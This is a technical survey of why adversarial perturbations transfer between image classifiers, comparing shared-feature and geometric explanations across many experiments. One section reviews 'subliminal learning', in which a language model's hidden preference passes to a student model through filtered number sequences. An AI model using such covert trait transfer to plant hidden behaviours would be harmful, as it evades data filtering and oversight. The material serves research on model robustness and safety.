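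The fixed-rule result is evidence against contamination as the main source of brittleness, because the robust part of a contaminated feature would lead a new network to the wrong answer. This reasoning may not hold if shared convolutional filters tie the feature's robust and brittle parts together. Goh agrees that the experiment distinguishes the two kinds of feature, although the formal definition does not.

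### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unperturbed. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for two passes reached 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A second ResNet-18, trained from random weights on only these unmodified pictures and their wrong labels, reached 49.7% test accuracy.

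The pictures can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a small convolutional network to classify MNIST's handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. The figure rose to 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures using the mean and variance of MNIST.

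Wallace interprets these results, and the relabelling experiment, as indirect distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Here the labels come from a trained model, so they give the new network information about that model. On this reading, the new network does well on CIFAR-10 because it has partly recovered the ResNet-50, which was already accurate, and the perturbations are just one way to produce pictures that the ResNet-50 classifies as t.

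A small example from Wallace shows how this could happen without any useful features. Wallace gave 32 random points in a square random labels and trained a small network to fit all 32. He then moved the points until the network classified them differently, and trained a second network on the moved points with the new labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels, where guessing would give 16. No pattern in the data predicts a random label, so the second network must have recovered some of the first network's decision boundary. The example has few points and only two dimensions, so it is more an illustration than evidence about image classifiers.

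Engstrom and colleagues reply that the relabelling experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture. They argue that the new network therefore cannot be copying weights and must be learning the same features, as they hypothesized. They add that if the ResNet-50's brittleness came from useless features (World 1), the new network would learn those and do badly on real pictures. They explain Wallace's results the same way. A mediocre classifier may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that picture and label learns the same association, which is correct often enough to help on the test set.

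They also doubt that consistent labels alone are enough to recover a deep network, which could fit far more labels than the training set contains. They note that Milli and colleagues could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran's dataset is stronger evidence for the same point, because its labels also agree with the attacked model, yet a new network trained on it learns very little.

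The reply answers part of the objection. If the new network classifies unmodified pictures correctly, it must have learned features that are useful on them. Wallace's experiments don't suggest otherwise, but they also don't show that those features are brittle, since a green background is plainly visible. On the fixed-rule data, the visible content points to the wrong answer, so it cannot do what the green background does in Wallace's experiment.

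The reply is less convincing about where the new network's features came from. The network may have learned them from the perturbed pictures, as the shared-feature account requires. But it may also have recovered part of the ResNet-50's function from pictures in which the relevant features predict nothing, and then applied that function to the test set. Changing the architecture makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because two architectures may generalize to new pictures in similar ways. Experiments that train on inputs unrelated to the task are a better test.

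### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in language models. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, even though they had filtered out all explicit references to the preference. They called this subliminal learning and reproduced it in a small network for MNIST.

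*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the MNIST experiment. The teacher and student networks each have ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It is never trained on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs, yet it can recognise digits afterwards.

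In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) report an average accuracy of 55.3% from a replication with three extra outputs and 100 random seeds. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that their student reached 75.16% when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.52%, about chance, when it did not.

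A short calculation explains the role of the initial weights. Let θ₀ be the common starting point, and let the teacher take one small training step to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ points against the gradient of the digit loss. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs on the noise images with respect to the weights. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

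ηJᵀJΔ,

and the inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. To first order, the student's digit loss therefore falls or stays the same, whatever the noise images look like. If the student starts from other weights, the gap between the two sets of outputs mostly reflects the different starting points, and the guarantee disappears.

Real training takes many steps, each with a small effect. Kitkana and Arora measured an average cosine of only 0.0075 between the student's training gradient and the gradient of the digit loss. When they removed the training gradient's component along the digit gradient at every step where the two aligned, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10.1%. A slight but consistent alignment can therefore have a large effect over many steps. However, these are gradients with respect to the weights, while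 transfer between image classifiers depends on gradients with respect to the input. The experiment did not measure whether the two networks have similar adversarial directions.

### How much of the starting point must match

Brockers and colleagues found that the student needs to share only some of the teacher's initial weights. They gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers but left its output layers matched to the teacher's. It still learned to recognise digits if there were enough extra outputs. It also learned when they replaced its fully connected layers with a convolutional network. But new weights for the digit outputs reduced its accuracy to chance. The student never trains these weights, so even a good hidden representation doesn't help if they can't map it to the right digits.

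This weakens the reply to Wallace, because a change of architecture does not prove that a student found its features in the training inputs. The convolutional student learned to read digits from a teacher with another design, even though it was trained on noise images that contain no digits. However, it shared the teacher's output weights and matched several continuous outputs per image, whereas a network trained on relabelled pictures starts with its own output weights and gets one class label per picture. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, where transfer is to be expected when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities and is more surprising when it is trained only on sampled words.

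For language models, a shared starting point usually means the same pretrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might matter. It found that an instruction to love some animal acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Some of the vector's effects, such as more talk of the animal, have the same meaning across models. Others, such as a change in which numbers the model tends to produce, are specific to one model. Filtering removes the first kind from the training data, and the remaining traces teach the vector mainly to a student that responds to it as the teacher does. In the paper's tests, steering vectors from the OLMo family of language models made number sequences from the Qwen family harder to predict.

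The dependence on a shared model is strong but not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared versions of Pythia, a family of small language models, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained each student on a teacher's number sequences and measured how much more probable the teacher's favourite animal became than in a matched control.

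| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the smallest effects in the table are well above what chance would produce, but the medians overstate the typical gain because they cover only the successful students. The initial weights do not always matter most. Among OLMo models, students with different initial weights but the same pretraining text had a median gain of 3.4 points, versus 2.1 for those with the same initial weights but different text. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found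 no consistent advantage for teachers and students that came from the same model.

### Telling features from shared parameters

In subliminal learning, an MNIST student learns to recognize digits by training on a teacher's outputs for noise inputs. Good accuracy after training on a model's outputs therefore does not prove that the training inputs contain useful features. The argument that distillation would fail in World 1 must also assume that the student cannot use weights it shares with the teacher. When that assumption holds, as in the test by Li and colleagues with different initial weights, the student learns nothing about digits from noise.

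The dependence on shared weights also suggests testing whether an effect survives when the student starts from fresh weights. If it disappears, the networks' shared parameters probably caused it. If it survives, it must have another cause, such as patterns in the data or a common tendency to learn certain functions.

The relabelling result passes this test. Ilyas and colleagues trained several architectures on the fixed-rule data, and a network with another architecture cannot start from the ResNet-50's weights. They also got the same results when they trained other architectures on the datasets they built by matching hidden values. Wallace's students started from fresh weights too, so shared parameters cannot explain his results.

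In the dispute about gradient alignment, this rules out shared initial weights as an explanation of the relabelling result, but it does not rule out the rest of the geometric account, including the effect of shared convolutional filters. The language-model results are only weak evidence that a shared architecture matters less than shared initial weights. In Pythia, students with the teacher's architecture but different initial weights gained about as little as students with another architecture. Stronger evidence for image classifiers would come from a network without convolutions that learned as much from the ResNet-50's perturbations as a convolutional network does.

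## Attacks and models built so that transfer fails

The relabelling experiments used perturbations from ordinary PGD. Other perturbations might fool a network just as well but teach a new network nothing. Nakkiran constructed such perturbations by designing them to fool one network but not others trained in the same way.

### An attack that spares other networks

The attack starts from a ResNet-18, f, trained on CIFAR-10, and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, trained for the same task from new random weights. Targeted PGD would lower only L(f, x, t), the loss of f for the wrong class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers

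L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y),

where y is the correct class. The first term draws f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks at the right one. For example, an ordinary attack that turns a dog into a "plane" might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Any network that associates blue with planes would respond to this, so the second term discourages it.

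The table compares the two attacks at the same limits, 8/255 per pixel value (L∞) or a Euclidean length of 2.5 (L2). The last two rows come from repeating the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, which relabels every cat as "deer".

| | PGD, L∞ | New attack, L∞ | PGD, L2 | New attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives class t | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fresh ResNet-18 gives class t | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
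| After relabelled training: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After relabelled training: shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools f almost as reliably as PGD does, but it almost never fools a ResNet-18 that wasn't used to construct it. Ten networks are enough to approximate an unseen network's gradient, because adding more helps little. If any two networks' gradients have a cosine of 0.3, the average of ten has a cosine of about 0.49 with a new network's gradient, and the average of infinitely many would reach only 0.55.

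The network trained on the relabelled pictures has learned the relabelling rule, so it calls unmodified cats "deer". Its answers therefore match the shifted labels more than 70% of the time, and its accuracy on the true labels falls well below the 10% expected from guessing. The second term of the loss may strengthen the association between cat features and the label "deer". It keeps the ten networks confident in "cat", so a picture labelled "deer" keeps its brittle evidence for "cat" and may gain more.

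With ordinary PGD, the visible content had more influence than the brittle patterns for the L∞ pictures (40.4% against 23.7%), but slightly less for the L2 pictures. Engstrom and colleagues had argued from their own data that new networks rely more on the brittle patterns. Whether they do evidently depends on the kind and size of the perturbation.

Nakkiran concludes that PGD finds features but that "bugs are abundant as well", meaning that nearly every picture has at least one small perturbation that fools the attacked network but not the others. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never denied that bugs exist. They say the result supports their view, because a network trained on perturbations that don't transfer doesn't learn to classify ordinary pictures.

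### What the ten networks have in common

The reply overlooks that the ten networks share an architecture and a training procedure as well as a task. Let g₀ be the input gradient of f's preference for t over y, and let g₁ to g₁₀ be the same gradients for the other networks. We can write each one as

gₖ = p + q + rₖ,

where p and q are common to all the networks and rₖ is peculiar to network k. Changes along p predict the label in natural pictures. Changes along q do not, and the networks share q only because of their design or training. The attack moves the picture along g₀ and against the average of the other gradients. If the two pulls are equally strong, the step is

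g₀ − (1/10) Σᵢ gᵢ = r₀ − (1/10) Σᵢ rᵢ,

so p and q both cancel. In practice the balance varies from step to step, because the ten losses are nearly flat while the networks are confident in y. But the attack suppresses whatever the networks share, and it would fail to transfer whether that was mostly p or mostly q.

| Direction of the perturbation | Fools a fresh network | Teaches a new network about real pictures |
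|---|---|---|
| Shared and predictive (p) | Yes | Yes |
| Shared but not predictive (q) | Yes | No |
| Peculiar to one network, predictive | No | Yes |
| Peculiar to one network, not predictive | No | No |

Nakkiran's result is therefore compatible with a large q, which would transfer without teaching.

The experiment does count against each network learning its own useful brittle patterns. Perturbations along such patterns would not fool other networks, but a new network trained on them would still learn something about the correct labels, and this one learned almost nothing. Most of the useful brittle patterns in a ResNet-18 therefore seem to be ones that other ResNet-18s also learn, as the shared-feature account assumes. Random targets would have made the test more sensitive, because under the fixed rule a faint pattern competes with the visible content.

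Crawford and colleagues also found that ordinary PGD perturbations survive data augmentation far better than non-transferring ones. They attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with a limit of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. The network still gave the attack's target class for 95.1% of the ordinary PGD pictures. For the non-transferring ones, it gave the target class only 3.9% of the time and the correct class 85.7% of the time. They interpret this as a sign that ordinary perturbations change features of the data, since training with such alterations encourages a network to use patterns that survive them. However, a convolutional network's responses to useless textures should also survive a small shift, so directions in q could pass this test too.

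Replacing the ten ResNets with ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 would separate p from q better. The attack would have to fool a ResNet-18 while the transformers still classified the images correctly, so it would suppress the predictive patterns that both designs learn, but not the directions that only ResNets share. If the perturbations still fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 but a new network learned little from them, q would have to be a substantial part of what ResNets share.

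### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, at least intuitively, has no brittle patterns to learn. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every pixel value 1) or all black (every value −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. Ten percent of the pictures have the wrong label. Overall brightness separates the classes so well that a linear classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value.

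Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel value was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data.

Fitting the wrong labels causes the change. A network that uses brightness alone can match about 90% of the training labels. To match the other thousand or so, it has to distinguish mislabelled white squares from correctly labelled ones by their pixel noise. Two white squares are typically about 4.5 apart in Euclidean distance, while a white and a black square are about 111 apart. The network must therefore change its output over much shorter distances than it would need to separate white from black.

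This explains why some brittleness is necessary, but not why it is so severe. A change of 0.01 to each value has a length of about 0.55, an eighth of the typical distance between two white squares. In principle, a classifier could make a small exception around each mislabelled picture and stay robust everywhere else.

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves that any classifier that fits enough randomly mislabelled examples must be vulnerable, because most pictures will then have a mislabelled one nearby. But the number of examples the theorem requires grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the data. For the squares and a perturbation of 0.01, that number is about 10³⁹⁹⁷. The paper also describes a distribution in which a classifier can fit far more examples than any real dataset contains, including the wrong labels, and still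 be robust almost everywhere. Label noise alone therefore does not explain the vulnerability of networks trained on ordinary amounts of data. The inductive bias of the network and its training must amplify the effect.

This matters for whether networks' gradients align, because separate training runs share an inductive bias. Apart from overall brightness, no direction in the squares predicts the label of a new picture. If two networks trained on separate sets of squares had aligned gradients along other directions, the cause would have to be their architecture or training. Nakkiran doesn't report comparing two networks this way, so the squares show that networks can be brittle along directions that don't predict the label, but not that they share those directions. Engstrom and colleagues point out that standard networks trained on the squares stay robust when there is no label noise or overfitting,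 which they take as further evidence that the dataset matters.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) also finds mislabelled pictures in real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and identifies memorised label noise as a source of adversarial vulnerability. The squares probably exaggerate the effect, though, because in experiments by Paleka and Sanyal, human labelling mistakes harmed robustness less than the same rate of random errors.

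### Whether the definition is vacuous

Under the formal definition of Ilyas and colleagues, even the squares have useful, non-robust features. The output of the overfitted ResNet-18 is one such feature if the network classifies new squares better than chance, because the output then correlates with the label and a change of 0.01 to the input reverses that correlation.

This supports Nakkiran's objection that the definition is vacuous. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart, like x₁ + 20x₃ in the earlier example, so we learn nothing about a dataset's structure from knowing that it contains non-robust features. Nakkiran wants a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, not on the training sample or the choice of classifiers.

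The objection is right about the definition, but it doesn't refute the relabelling results. One could instead define a useful brittle pattern by the experiment itself, so that a perturbation contains one if training on it helps a new network classify unmodified pictures. The squares would probably fail this test, while PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 pass it.

But the revised definition depends on the new network's architecture, since one network may learn from a perturbation that another learns nothing from. "Features of the data" then means features that a certain family of networks can learn. The shared-feature account can still be correct, but the data alone cannot explain the alignment.

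### A task that separates two models

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues constructed a case in which two accurate models learn different features from the same pictures. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and single-step gradient attacks of Euclidean length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

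They then altered two pixels, a and b, in the centre of every picture so that their values have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Neither value alone predicts the class, so a linear score such as w₁a + w₂b cannot use them to tell the classes apart. A quadratic model can use the product ab, which is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7.

After training on these pictures, both models were still vulnerable, but to different perturbations. The usual attack fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign relation between the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, although an attacker could fool both models at once by combining the perturbations.

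The two model designs stayed the same when the pattern was added to the data, so the designs alone can't explain the original transfer rate. The data and the designs together determined which features the models shared. This is good evidence that transfer can depend on learning the same features, but weak evidence about ResNets. A linear and a quadratic model have little architecture in common, and the added pattern is an unusually good predictor that only one of them can use.

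The same work also contains an opposite example, in which the data cause models to share a weakness. On the original digits, Tramèr and colleagues moved each picture towards the average of the other class, a direction calculated without using any model. A shift of length 4 reduced the linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The direction is useful by construction, but the change can be visible, since some of the altered pictures show a faint trace of the other digit.

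### Networks trained not to share directions

Several groups have come close to training accurate networks that share no adversarial directions, even though the networks have the same architecture and training data. This suggests that common data and a common architecture do not force networks to align.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, trained sets of three to eight ResNet-18s together on CIFAR-10. The loss rewards correct classification and penalises any increase in one network's loss when the image moves along another network's gradient. For the first few passes, it also penalises positive cosines between the networks' gradients. With three networks, accuracy was 94.1% on unmodified images and 96.2% on PGD images computed on another network in the set. With eight, the figures were 93.5% and 92.1%. The training had separated the networks' weaknesses, but each network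 remained defenceless against attacks computed on itself.

The cosine penalty alone did not achieve this. Although the penalty was still falling late in training, accuracy under attacks from other members was only 21%, compared with 85.9% for the transfer penalty without the cosine penalty. Low gradient alignment is therefore easier to achieve than low transfer. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the loss is too curved for the angle between gradients at the starting picture to determine what happens further away.

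In *DVERGE* (2020), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make networks learn different brittle features. They took a picture with label y and changed it slightly so that a hidden layer of one network responded as it would to an unrelated picture. They then trained the other networks to classify the result as y, which teaches them to ignore the brittle patterns the first network uses. In a set of three ResNet-20s trained this way on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of successful attacks on one member fooled another. When they applied Kariyappa and Qureshi's cosine penalty, more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three networks.

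In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) first trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST and forced their weights to be different distances apart. The distance had no effect on transfer, and a linear map could predict one network's late hidden layer from the other's almost perfectly. They then added a penalty for this predictability. In one comparison of the networks' main directions of variation, the R² of a linear fit fell from 0.991 to 0.605. Transfer fell considerably, except under large perturbations. Accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for the convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the penalty made the networks learn different non-robust features, but it applies to shared directions whether or not they predict the label.

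A constraint on training can increase transfer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2024), in *LOTOS*, limited how fast the outputs of ResNet-18s could change with the input. Each network became more robust, but attacks transferred between them more often. Smaller gradients in the target model should reduce transfer, other things being equal, so the limit may have made the networks sensitive to more similar changes in the input. Making corresponding layers respond to different directions counteracted the increase in transfer.

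These experiments show that classifiers can have the same data and architecture without their adversarial directions being forced to align. Accurate classifiers with largely separate weaknesses are possible under these conditions, but ordinary training produces ones that share weaknesses. An explanation of the alignment therefore has to include the inductive bias of training, whether the shared directions come from common brittle features or common geometry.

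The eight networks of Abdelnabi and Fritz were only about 0.6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one. If the shared brittle patterns carry a real signal, a network without them needs other useful patterns to stay accurate. Either CIFAR-10 contains several interchangeable sets of useful brittle patterns, or the shared directions contributed little to accuracy. One test would be to relabel the adversarial examples of each network in such a group and train new networks on them. If the new networks learned to classify real pictures from every member's perturbations, the data would have to contain several sets of useful patterns.

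Some of the jointly trained networks' resistance to transfer may be a learned response to one another's attacks rather than a result of using separate features. A single-step attack on one of the three networks left the others 98.6% accurate, which is higher than their accuracy on unmodified pictures. An attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label, and networks that train on one another's gradients could learn to use it.

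### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Ordinary PGD perturbations transfer between models, and a classifier trained on the perturbed images, labeled with the attack's target class, generalizes to clean images. Bugs of Nakkiran's kind appear only when the attacker adds a loss term designed to produce them. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that features are the main cause of adversarial examples.

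This is true at the perturbation sizes most experiments use, but less clearly at smaller ones. Most of the successful PGD attacks that Crawford and colleagues made with a perturbation limit of 1/255 barely affected other networks. They conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, and that gradient attacks switch to features once the limit is large enough.

Their measure may count too many bugs at small sizes, because it compares the networks' output probabilities. Suppose a perturbation along a shared direction halves a network's margin between two classes, from 10 to 5 in raw scores. The picture is now halfway to the boundary, but the probability of the correct class has fallen only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Some of the apparent bugs could therefore be perturbations along shared directions that were not quite strong enough to fool a second network.

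The argument also treats bugs and features as the only possibilities, and it assumes that bugs don't transfer. But if networks shared a direction because of their design, and it predicted nothing, it would be a bug that transfers. Ordinary PGD would find it without any extra term, and Nakkiran's attack would remove it along with the useful features. The evidence favours features over bugs peculiar to one network, at least for larger perturbations, but it does not yet favour them over shared bugs. To detect shared bugs, an attack would have to fool many networks with perturbations from which a new network learns nothing about real pictures.

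## Models trained on disjoint data

The jointly trained networks were trained on the same images, and only their training objective kept them from sharing weaknesses. Researchers have also trained networks in the ordinary way on different data. The datasets can differ in their individual images, in the distribution those images come from, or in their classes. The two accounts predict different results when the distribution or the classes differ.

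| What differs | What usually stays the same | Shared-feature account | Geometric account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures from one distribution | Classes, useful features, architecture | Transfer survives if both samples are large enough to reveal the same features | Transfer survives |
| Distribution of the pictures | Task, architecture | Transfer falls, because fewer brittle features predict the label in both | Transfer survives |
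| Classes | General kind of picture | Transfer survives mainly between classes with features in common | Transfer survives whatever the classes |

### Disjoint samples from one distribution

A network that fits its training set perfectly also fits coincidences in that set, such as a speck that appears in several pictures of one class. Two networks trained on the same pictures can both become sensitive to that speck, even though it doesn't help predict the class of new pictures. Training the networks on disjoint samples removes this cause of alignment between their adversarial directions.

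A short calculation shows what remains. Let ū(S) be the average unit input gradient at a fixed test picture, taken over random seeds, for networks trained on the set S. By the earlier formula, two networks trained on the same S have an expected cosine of ‖ū(S)‖². Two networks trained on independent sets have an expected cosine of ‖E[ū(S)]‖², where the average runs over training sets. The difference, averaged over S, is

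E‖ū(S)‖² − ‖E[ū(S)]‖² = E‖ū(S) − E[ū(S)]‖²,

which cannot be negative. On average, then, a common training set can only add to the alignment, and what it adds is exactly the part of the gradient that varies from one training set to the next. The remaining ‖E[ū(S)]‖² cannot come from memorised quirks, but it could come from the distribution, the architecture or the training procedure.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ran this experiment in the first study of adversarial examples in neural networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They split MNIST's 60,000 training digits in half. They trained two fully connected networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and one with 123 and 456, and another 100-100 network on the second half. For each network, they then searched for the smallest change to each test digit that would make the network misclassify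 it. These changes had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the other networks' error rates under attack, in both directions between the two halves, for these changes and for the same changes enlarged to 0.1.

| Source and target | Size 0.06 | Size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same digits, different layer sizes | 26.2%, 6.3% | 98%, 96% |
| Disjoint digits, same layer sizes | 5.9%, 8.2% | 43%, 27% |
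| Disjoint digits, different layer sizes | 5.1%, 8.2% | 22%, 50% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The networks misclassified about 2% of unmodified digits, so noise had almost no effect. At the larger size, perturbations still transferred between networks that shared no training images, but about a third as often as between networks trained on the same images. Changing the layer sizes as well as the training images made almost no difference on average (36% against 35%). However, this is a small change in architecture, and each row of the table comes from a single pair of networks.

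Results from a single pair of networks can be misleading because random seeds also affect transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two VGG-19 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 data from different starting weights, testing each one's perturbations on 100 other networks. Transferability matched between the two source networks in roughly 80% of cases. Without the cases of zero transfer, the match rate fell to 14% for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones.

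Transfer also survives when the samples are much smaller. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split MNIST's training digits into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each type on each set. They attacked the convolutional networks and the logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, by changing each pixel by 0.3 in a single step, following the sign of the gradient. More than 94% of the perturbations transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between convolutional networks. Transfer was weaker between support vector machines, between decision trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers.

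A step of 0.3 is large, but its size alone doesn't explain these rates. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise of that size, their fully connected networks misclassified only 4% to 5% of digits, and their linear classifiers 11% to 23%.

Logistic regression shows most clearly how a distribution can align two models. Its training loss is convex, so different runs converge toward the same solution, and it does not apply filters across the image. The five models agree because their five samples give similar estimates of the same weights, an effect that can be calculated exactly for Gaussian data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave largely like linear models, and that this explains transfer across architectures and training sets. But two linear models can have weights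 that point in different directions, and in logistic regression the data mostly determines that direction.

### Crossing data with architecture

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They split each development set into two halves with no patient in common, then trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks from random starting weights. The source and target networks could therefore share an architecture, training images, both or neither.

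The perturbations were at most 1% of the range of pixel values. The table gives the target's AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model ranks a diseased picture above a healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower AUC means stronger transfer.

| Source model | Retina | Chest | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same pictures | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
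| Same architecture, disjoint pictures | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same pictures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, disjoint pictures | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

When Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, the AUC stayed within 0.01 of its value without an attack, so the damage from the original perturbations came from their pattern rather than the amount of change.

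When the networks shared an architecture, training them on disjoint images reduced the attack's effect by 29% for retinal images, 30% for chest images and 57% for lymph node images. When the architectures differed, using disjoint images still mattered for the retinal task but made little difference for the other two. So in those two tasks, sharing training images helped the attack mainly when the networks also shared an architecture. One plausible reason is that networks with the same architecture memorise the same images in similar ways.

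Bortsova and colleagues also trained lymph-node networks on a tenth of one half of the data, about 15,000 image patches. These scored 0.81 without an attack, not far below the 0.87 of networks trained on the whole half. Yet perturbations from a source with the same architecture, trained on the other half, lowered their score only to 0.78. This suggests that a shared architecture is not enough for strong transfer. One explanation, consistent with the shared-feature account, is that the sample was too small to reveal the same brittle patterns. But the networks trained on it may also have had a flatter loss, in which case equally aligned perturbations would have done less damage.

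Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the overlap between the models' training sets in steps, from no shared images to all of them. They trained every ResNet on half of the original data to keep the training set size fixed. The correlation between overlap and transfer was 0.82 on Mini-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 100 classes), 0.81 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images), 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.43 on CIFAR-10.

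Richards and colleagues do not explain these differences. The two datasets with strong correlations have far fewer images per class, and the networks trained on them for 200 passes instead of 10 or 20. Both conditions favour memorisation, which would make a common training set matter more. The perturbations were also very large, up to 0.3 per pixel value, more than nine times the usual 8/255. The weak and negative correlations may therefore partly reflect simple damage to the images, a problem Wang and colleagues warn about.

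Most of this evidence measures transfer rather than alignment. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that two properties, the similarity of the models' gradients and the smoothness of the source model, together explained nearly as much of the variation in attack success as a larger set of four. A source model trained on fewer images might therefore produce attacks that transfer less because its loss is rougher, even if its gradients align equally well with the target's. *FlyHack* measured cosines for every pair among 56 models, and clustering the models by cosine did not separate the fly models from the convolutional networks, but it compared architectures rather than amounts of shared data. Measuring the terms in the formula above would require cosines between models trained from several seeds, both on the same training set and on disjoint ones.

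### Different distributions for one task

The two accounts predict different results when the distribution changes but the architecture doesn't. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) studied classifiers that use accelerometer readings to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Their datasets included UCI, from 30 people who carried a phone at the waist in a laboratory; MHEALTH, from ten people with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle; and Daily Log, from seven people going about their daily lives.

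Attacks transferred well when all models were trained on the same data. An iterative gradient attack on a neural network, which could change each reading by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, fooled five other kinds of classifier 84% to 90% of the time on UCI and 52% to 80% on Daily Log. Between datasets, the same attack succeeded 8% of the time from UCI to MHEALTH and 33% from Daily Log to UCI. With a limit of 0.9, which is 45% of the whole range, the best attacks succeeded 40% and 83% of the time, respectively. Targeted attacks from UCI to MHEALTH never succeeded.

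Consistent with the shared-feature account, Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that this happens because distant distributions share few non-robust features. They also report that targeted attacks transfer better when the target model is more accurate on the source model's unmodified data, and they take that accuracy as a measure of shared features.

The two sets of tests differ in more than the data distribution, though. The tests on common data used 45 summary statistics per recording and several kinds of classifier, while the tests between datasets used raw readings and convolutional networks. The datasets also have different lists of activities.

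A cleaner test in the same work varied only the sensor's position, with the same people, activities and network design.

| Source and target sensors | Highest untargeted transfer | Highest targeted transfer | Target's accuracy on source's unmodified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist to chest | Over 90% | 80% | 23.6% |
| Chest to ankle | 40% | About 0% | 18.8% |
| Ankle to wrist | 98% | 0% | 19.9% |

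Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the strong targeted transfer from wrist to chest to the closeness of the two sensors. But the chest network classified unmodified wrist data almost as poorly as the other target networks classified unmodified data from their sources. Accuracy on the source's data therefore barely distinguishes the wrist-to-chest pair from the pairs with no targeted transfer.

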